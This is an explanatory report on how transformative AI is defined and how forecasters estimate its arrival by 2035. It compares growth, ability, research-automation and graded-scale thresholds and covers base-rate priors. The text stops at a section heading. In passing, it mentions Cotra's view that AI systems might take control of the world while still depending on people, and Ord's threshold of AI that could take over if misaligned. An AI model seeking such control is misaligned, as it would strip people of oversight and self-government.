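# Transformative AI by 2035: how the threshold is defined and how far away it may be

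## What transformative AI means and why 2035 is the usual horizon

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters and grant-makers use the term when they ask how soon AI might change the world on that scale. Two better-known terms overlap with TAI but describe what a system can do rather than its effect on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though sources define that threshold differently. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field.

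### Karnofsky's definition

The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He focused on AI's effects because he wanted to know which causes could affect the most people most deeply. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were the biggest developments he could think of in history, so he used them as the standard for comparison. He left aside whether a machine could be conscious or have emotions because this had no bearing on how many people AI could affect or how deeply.

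Karnofsky also wanted the term to cover AI that lacks many human abilities. Suppose a system could read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but do little else. It would not be AGI, yet it might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Excluding such systems would also have made his forecast later, because he based it partly on there being many possible routes to TAI, some of which do not require machines to replicate most of what human brains do.

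The short definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
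- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

This definition again depends on abilities, at least in its conditions about science and jobs. That is a sensible compromise, since people can test whether a system does a job long before they can tell whether a revolution has happened. Karnofsky conceded that even this version is far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. Other forecasters have since proposed more precise tests.

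### How large a change the term implies

Many people take "transformative" to mean something much milder. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use it for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, tried to clear up the confusion in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, where he points out that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" typically refers to a far smaller transformation than the one his organisation had in mind.

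Muehlhauser's 2017 investigation *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* provides evidence for the size of the change used as the benchmark for transformative AI. It tracks six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people living above extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies. All six stay nearly flat for most of that time, then rise sharply shortly after 1800. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years across the whole pre-industrial era, while the best post-industrial average exceeds the best pre-industrial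 one by about 36 years.

No other event in recorded history produced a change nearly as large on these charts. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5% and the Second World War about 2.9%, but none of them permanently changed the trend in the six measures. The Scientific Revolution and the later waves of technology known as the second and third industrial revolutions didn't bring a change of similar size either. Even a universal cure for cancer would have a much smaller effect, adding only about 2.8 years to life expectancy in the United States.

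The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of West and East, and there is no long-run record of people's happiness or the quality of their social lives. Muehlhauser also assumes, without trying to show, that the industrial revolution caused the bend. The size of the change matters more than its cause for defining TAI, and a more than thirtyfold rise in income per person would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

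### Where the horizon comes from

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He relied only a little on surveys of researchers and extrapolated trends. The survey he thought most useful implied a 10% chance of machines that can do most human professions by 2024 or 2034, depending on whether one uses the median or the mean answer, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long conversations with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic. The advisers had listed the core unsolved problems in AI, and none clearly required decades of trial and error.

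The 2036 figure began as a lower bound that Karnofsky needed to decide whether the subject deserved funding, and the date did not come from a model.

The year 2035 has a similar origin. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* looks ten years ahead from 2025 and calls any scenario in which TAI arrives by 2035 a short timeline. It argues that several routes make this plausible, but it does not estimate the probability. Its author had tried to build a simple model and found the results wildly sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

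The two round-number windows start nine years apart but happen to end at almost the same time. What counts as a short timeline has also changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, whereas now many people with *long* timelines expect human-level AI within that period. 2035 looks late to some forecasters, who now talk about 2027.

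### Distance, rate and changes in the rate

Nearly every estimate rests on the same calculation. The forecaster chooses a threshold, meaning an observable condition that must be met before TAI counts as having arrived, and measures the distance from today's AI to that threshold in some unit. Dividing that distance by the rate of progress gives a date. The forecaster then has to consider whether the rate will stay the same.

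Forecasters often measure the distance to transformative AI in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the operations, the same training compute counts as twice as much effective compute. The measure therefore rises with better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Other forecasters use the length of tasks AI can complete, or economic growth.

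Forecasters often have to convert one measure of AI progress into another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a threshold it calls the Automated Coder. Its model depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, which nobody can observe. The group first estimated this amount from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admit that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The group has since added two other ways to estimate the amount, one based on how much AI speeds up software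 engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

A deeper worry applies to all these units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares them with the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. AI capability has no such scale. Benchmark scores and similar measures are related to capability but not identical to it, so a straight line in the unit may correspond to a quite different trend in capability. We can still divide distance by rate to estimate the time left, but the estimate has the same weakness.

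As of December 2026, public models are improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research, and those skills are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up research at OpenAI, though their performance remains uneven. OpenAI's September report of the same name describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

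An invented example shows how much the last step of the calculation matters. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the threshold is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away (a factor of a million), and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. At a constant rate *r*, covering a distance *D* takes *T* = *D*/*r* years. Here that is six years, so arrival comes at the end of 2032. If the rate doubles after two years, with four orders of magnitude still to go, the remainder takes two years and arrival moves up to the end of 2030. If the rate halves at that point instead, the remainder takes eight years and arrival slips to the end of 2036, after the 2035 horizon.

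Shortages of data, money or electrical power could slow AI progress. Recursive improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, could speed it up. The arrival date of transformative AI would then depend on when the loop starts, how fast each round goes and how long the gains last. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would reach a threshold it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives July or September 2027 if the recent pace stays fixed. A fuller model, in which automation keeps raising the pace, gives a median of February 2027, although part of the difference arises because that model starts from a higher estimate of today's AI's research judgement.

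### Three different dates

Forecasts also date different events. A company may run a transformative system in its own data centres before anyone outside uses it. Wide use by businesses and governments comes later, and the effects on incomes, health or the balance of power may take longer still. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists the development of a system and its impact on the physical world as separate meanings of "timelines". Convergence Analysis dates TAI by its first appearance in a lab, not by its spread through society. Ord sets the threshold closer to the effects on society, with examples that include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the global rate of technological progress.

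There is already a gap between the AI that exists and the AI in use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. Anyone who follows only public models therefore learns about the most advanced ones late.

The industrial revolution in Britain ran from roughly 1760 to 1830, but most of the gains in Muehlhauser's six measures came well after it. Muehlhauser therefore adds that the forecast for 2036 required only that developments in AI had "locked in" the full impact by then, in the way that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain by 1810. This is a reasonable reading of "precipitates", the verb in Karnofsky's original wording. But it makes the forecast hard to check, because even a statistician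 with all six charts in 1810 could hardly have known that those effects were coming.

### How to read a forecast

When forecasters name a year, it is usually one point on a probability distribution. Ord gives the example of a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held earlier in 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The distribution's peak, or mode, was in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he gave even odds of arrival, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median was later than the peak because the distribution had a long tail of late dates.

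The useful number for 2035 is the total probability up to that year. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. That gives 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, so the figure for the end of 2035 lies in between. Ord's own median is 2038, and he gives about a one-in-five chance in the next five years, so his figure for 2035 is between about 20% and 50%. Both forecasts leave substantial probability on either side of 2035, so comparing only their medians would exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the difference also comes from their thresholds, since Ord means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

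Distributions can also move quickly. By November 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same update they urge companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. Mowshowitz, who read the same evidence, puts the odds of arrival in 2027 at somewhat less than even. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much delay it would cause. As an invented example, suppose the chance of TAI by 2035 is 80% without a slowdown and 40% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%.

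## Ways to make the threshold checkable

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if people can later agree on what happened. The definition "comparable to the industrial revolution" makes this difficult because it does not specify what to measure, when to measure it, or who decides whether the threshold has been met. If in 2034 AI handles most customer service and has designed several new drugs, while world output grows by 5% a year, two forecasters could both read the definition correctly and still disagree. One might compare these changes with Britain in the 1780s and conclude that the revolution has begun, while the other might compare them with the rise in incomes and life expectancy by 1900 and conclude that nothing on that scale has happened.

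*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) examines four definitions of TAI and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what would count as radical. The definitions that mention the industrial revolution do not specify what a comparable change would look like. Economic historians do not agree that the steam engine, or any other single technology, caused the revolution. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to compare AI with the steam engine, with the century of change in Britain or with the self-sustaining growth that followed.

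Forecasters therefore replace the phrase with something more observable: economic growth, breadth of ability, the automation of research or a position on a scale of impact. This usually has a drawback, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain for prediction markets in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. A market needs concrete criteria to pay out, and these narrow the target, which makes it easier to reach. Market forecasts are therefore probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

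### Growth in world output

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often express TAI as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would also bring growth to about 30%.

At an annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 23 years at 3% (0.693 / 0.0296) and about 2.6 years at 30% (0.693 / 0.262). After a decade, the world economy would be about a third larger at 3% growth and nearly fourteen times as large at 30%.

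Anyone could check this threshold in the national accounts without arguing about what intelligence is. It also covers the whole economy, including farms, building sites and hospitals, so AI that works well only in demonstrations would not meet it.

The main drawback is delay, because statistical agencies publish figures after the year has ended and then revise them. A single year of very fast growth could also be a rebound from a war or a pandemic. Output is an imperfect measure of change too. If AI made good legal advice almost free, people would be much better off, but the market value of legal services might fall. A government could use AI surveillance or autonomous weapons to seize lasting control while growth stayed at 3%. Economists also disagree about whether growth of 30% is possible, so the accuracy of a forecast that uses this threshold depends partly on which side is right.

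### Breadth of ability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI that the panel used in spring 2026. The system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

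- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than directly forecasting when a system would meet these conditions. The date therefore also depends on how quickly the panel recognises that a system meets them.

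Fixing the human standard at 2025 is sensible, because professionals who work with AI will improve and the standard would otherwise keep rising. Other details of the definition could make the date later or earlier. The word "every" allows the slowest occupation to delay the date, even if AI already outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers. The 90% figure could make the date too early, because an employer may still need a person for the remaining tenth of the tasks. An AI that prepares accounts perfectly but cannot tell when a client is hiding something might pass the test without replacing many accountants. A company could also keep a far more capable system for its own use without meeting the definition, because nobody outside could buy it.

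A footnote in the same publication words the threshold differently, requiring a commercial system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very best, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. AI could easily meet the two versions on different dates.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is also measured against top experts, across virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes this more precise with a thought experiment in which the future system is placed in today's economy, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It counts as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of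 them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

LEAP counts tasks, whereas this test counts whole jobs. TED-AI is stricter on that point, because an AI that does nine-tenths of a job has not automated it. But TED-AI can fail at 5% of the jobs, while LEAP's AGI cannot fail in any office occupation, so neither threshold strictly implies the other. Since nobody can send a future system back to the present, people will have to judge whether it would have passed.

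The group places artificial superintelligence (ASI) further out, and defines it by how far it exceeds the best human. ASI must be ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median professional. To measure these gaps, the group converts a system's ability into a percentile of an imagined, unlimited population of trained people, then converts that percentile into standard deviations from the median. If the best human were four standard deviations above the median, ASI would be twelve above it. Others, such as thezvi, use "superintelligence" more loosely, for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project treats as a much earlier milestone.

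Shorter definitions leave even more room for disagreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, because the model still could not do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can dispute both which tasks count and which humans set the standard. METR has used a wording that includes "complex, months-long projects", which rules out systems that do well only on short tasks.

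Psychologists' tests can be used to measure breadth. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by Dan Hendrycks and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. A single score is easy to track, but it can hide a severe weakness in one area, such as long-term memory in the models tested.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the researchers interpreted the questions' wording.

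Contracts can also depend on whether a company has reached AGI. *Scientific American*'s "Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence" describes the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025. Microsoft keeps first rights to use OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify the declaration.

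Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a threshold that includes physical work. This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. The systems would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips and repair the power grid. The threshold depends on deployment as well as ability, because an AI with the ability to run a power station can't do so if people haven't given it the robots it needs. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still work in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them.

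### Automation of research

AI might transform the world without doing most jobs. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* proposed a narrower threshold called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI, either a single system or a collection of systems, that could take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology.

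The argument for this threshold is that a shortage of human minds limits innovation. Computers already help scientists, but the number of people grows slowly. PASTA could copy itself, and the copies would produce more ideas, including cheaper ways to run still more copies. Karnofsky thought this loop could cause explosive scientific progress even if the systems never became better than people at research.

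The definition does not specify how much faster science has to go, or whether "all of the human activities" includes work with test tubes and machinery. If it does, PASTA cannot arrive before robots or other automated laboratories can do that work. Its arrival might be hard to date in any case, since Karnofsky expected many separate products to take over parts of the work until eventually none of it required a person.

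The AI Futures Project focuses on research into AI itself, which it divides into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its testable version, an Automated Coder (AC) with 5% of a company's computing power must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must meet that standard and, with 1% of the company's computing power, also match a research staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher.

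Both tests compare AI working alone with people working alone. The group also describes AC as replacing the whole coding staff and SAR as making human researchers obsolete, but those are stronger claims, because a company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still get better results from using both. The standard for SAR also varies a little. The model's notes refer to the best researchers at the company, and Lifland and colleagues to the best in the world.

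Companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers to test whether they have an AC, so forecasters rely on indirect signs. The values they look for can change considerably while the definition stays the same. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Claude model, cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. Another sign is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift corresponding to AC as 20 times, whereas the group's full model implied 32.

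Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold with practical consequences. The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and crossing the threshold calls for much stronger security and closer monitoring of AI development. It applies to AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in areas such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. In the version of July 2026, it considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

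- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
- There is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of the automation of AI research.

"Dramatic acceleration" means that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

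In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

This takes far more than twice the research labour. If training compute still grows threefold, algorithmic progress has to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the rate of algorithmic progress would have to rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that rate rises with the square root of labour. With the same computing power, doubling it takes four times the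 labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that labour would have to increase about tenfold.

The acceleration condition is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. Anthropic decided in July that steady progress would not meet the condition, even if it was steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown in other inputs, since the trend might simply continue. The company had also revised the threshold in April, and its 2025 policy had set separate levels for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also writes the definition, holds most of the data and makes the decision, although outside reviewers examine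 its risk reports. Cotra argued in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company had written only that it "may imminently" do so.

### Graded scales

A scale avoids having to sort every outcome into transformative or not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels, all of which involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo once it has happened:

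- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. A widespread rise in economic productivity would be a key sign.
- *Radically transformative AI* could also cause "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. This is the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

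TAI in Karnofsky's sense therefore corresponds to the radical level, and not to the one that bears its name.

All three levels refer to the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. Referring to potential allows earlier warning but makes the scale harder to check. If someone says in 2030 that a system has radical potential, proof may take decades. If the change never comes, it will be hard to tell whether the system lacked the potential or people failed to use it.

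The lower levels might not give warning of the higher ones either. Steam power helped start a much wider transformation, but nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading directly to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radically transformative AI could arrive without a milder stage first, though they regard this as an open question.

Forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute describes level 7 as a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 as a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. TAI as Karnofsky defines it starts at about level 9.

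The scale is quick to explain and separates people who expect AI to matter as much as electricity from those who expect it to matter as much as agriculture. But no instrument can measure the importance of a technology the way a seismometer measures an earthquake. LEAP's experts raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 within nine months. It is hard to know what an increase of a fifth of a level means, or whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The distribution of answers over the levels is more informative than the average.

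### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | What is measured | Who decides | Does physical work count? | Does cost count? | When the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | World output | Statistical agencies | Yes | Only through prices | Very late, after at least a year of data |
| LEAP's AGI | Tasks in every non-physical occupation | A majority of the panel | No | Yes, up to five times human cost | After release, once the panel agrees |
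| TED-AI | Remote jobs AI could fully automate | Forecasters, by judgement | No | Through a limit on computing power | Before wide use |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Whether AI could persist and multiply without people | Nobody specified | Yes | No | Late, after robots can run the supply chain |
| PASTA | Human work in science and technology that AI can do | Nobody specified | Where research requires it | No | Before most effects on society |
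| AC | AI coders alone against human coders alone | Forecasters or the AI company | No | Through a limit on computing power | Very early |
| SAR | AI researchers alone against top human researchers alone | Forecasters or the AI company | No | Through a limit on computing power | Early |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Replacement of its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | The company, with outside review | Not in current evaluations | Only for replacement | Early |
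| Radically transformative AI | Potential to change human progress and wellbeing radically | Nobody specified | Yes | No | Early for potential, late for proof |
| Technological Richter Scale, level 9 | Impact compared with past technologies | Each respondent | Yes | No | Late |

Two thresholds that describe the same ability can be met at different dates if their cost limits differ. An AI worker that costs five times as much as a person passes LEAP's cost test, but few employers would choose it unless it were also faster or better. Karnofsky's condition about ordinary jobs would be met later because it requires roughly human cost.

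### One history with several dates

In a hypothetical case, a company automates AI research in year 0. By year 2, AI can do office work and is doing it across the economy, and in year 8 world output grows by 30%. The automated researchers run within every cost limit, and the company sells its office system without delay.

AC and SAR arrive by year 0. Anthropic's threshold is also met by then, because the models can replace the research staff. It might be met a year or two earlier, since the pace of progress could double while people were still doing part of the work. TED-AI arrives between years 0 and 2, because it requires only that AI be able to do remote jobs, whether or not they have been automated. LEAP's AGI arrives in about year 2 if the panel agrees promptly.

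The history does not give a date for PASTA, because PASTA takes more than automating AI research, and the remaining delay depends on how much of the rest of science requires physical work. A self-sufficient AI population requires robots, so it could arrive before or after year 8. Explosive growth begins in year 8, but the figures come out in year 9, and cautious economists might want another year or two of data. People would probably place AI at level 9 of the Richter scale at about the same time, though some would do so much sooner.

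Suppose year 0 is 2029. AI research is then automated in 2029, office work in 2031, and explosive growth arrives in 2037. TAI arrives by the end of 2035 under the research and office-work thresholds, but not under the growth threshold. Two forecasters who agree on when each event will happen could therefore give dates for TAI eight years apart because they use different thresholds.

Sarma and colleagues give a similar example from real debates. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. To compare their forecasts, one has to ask the computer scientist how long the effects will take, or the economist when the ability will exist.

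### Ability or impact

The main argument for ability thresholds is that they give more time to prepare. A company can test a model before releasing it, whereas growth figures show change only after it has happened. Dangerous abilities in hacking or biology can matter before a system is widely used, so Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on abilities. They think policy on jobs and education can wait for economic signs, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Cotra thinks AI systems might even take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work. In that case, a growth threshold could give no warning.

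Impact thresholds have the advantage of measuring AI's effect on people, which is what Karnofsky cared about. They also account for obstacles that ability tests leave out, such as regulation, distrust, equipment shortages and the small part of a job that AI cannot do. If a system meets a definition of AGI but daily life stays the same, the definition was a poor substitute for TAI.

The choice matters more the longer impact lags behind ability. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated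 and already automates whatever it can. This is a good reason to expect AI companies to use automated researchers soon after they exist, but a much weaker reason to expect equally fast change in hospitals, farms and construction firms, which also contribute to world output.

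## Estimates from base rates and chains of conditions

Some forecasters estimate the date of transformative AI with almost no information about current AI systems. They ask how long people have been trying to build it, how often similar efforts succeed, or how many separate conditions must be met first. From the answers, they make a rough estimate of what probability might be reasonable before studying the technology itself.

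### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

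For a technology that nobody has built yet, the record contains only failures. After *m* failures, the rule gives a chance of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) that the next trial fails too. The chance that the next *n* trials all fail is the product of *n* such fractions:

(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) × (*m* + 2)/(*m* + 3) × … × (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + 1) = (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain.

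Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, with nine more trials by the end of 2035. The chance that all nine also fail is 71/80, or about 89%, so the chance of success is about 11%.

The 11% estimate does not account for how difficult the goal is. The same method would give 11% for an Automated Coder, for AI that can do all office work, for AI that can also run the world's factories, and for any other goal that a field had pursued without success since 1956.

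### A lower first-year chance

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on Laplace's rule. He asked what someone should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and learning each year only how much labour and computing power AI research was using and whether AGI existed yet. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. A prior is a probability held before looking at particular evidence, and Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it includes some common sense about how long ambitious projects take.

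Applied at the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule would also have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials. The decades of failure since then only partly offset that optimistic starting point, so the later forecasts are too high as well.

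He therefore makes the first-year chance an input. If that chance is 1/*N*, and the prior still contains one imaginary success, the chance of success in the next year after *m* failures is 1/(*N* + *m*). The chance of no success in the next *n* years is (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m* + *n* − 1), which is Laplace's formula when *N* is 2. A first-year chance of 1/*N* implies even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 years.

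To choose *N*, Davidson looks at four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he takes 1 in 300 as a conservative first-year chance and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one. He considers this the most informative class.
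- **Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** If there are about ten and fewer than one is likely to succeed within a decade, the first-year chance for any one of them should be below about 1 in 100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** History offers perhaps two, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have resolved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. Davidson considers this the least informative class, though it has the best data.

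Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide from an AI research group, gives his best guess for the first year as 4%, but that is the resulting chance by 2036.

The choice of this number greatly affects the forecast. The middle column of the table gives Davidson's results, and the last column applies the same formula to the nine years from 2027 to 2035.

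| First-year chance | AGI by end of 2036, given none by end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2035, given none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Seventy years of failure barely change the lower estimates. Someone who starts with an annual chance of 1 in 300 moves only to 1 in 370, because a project that might take three centuries would probably not have finished yet. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed for so long. Davidson finds that putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% requires relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

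### Counting effort instead of years

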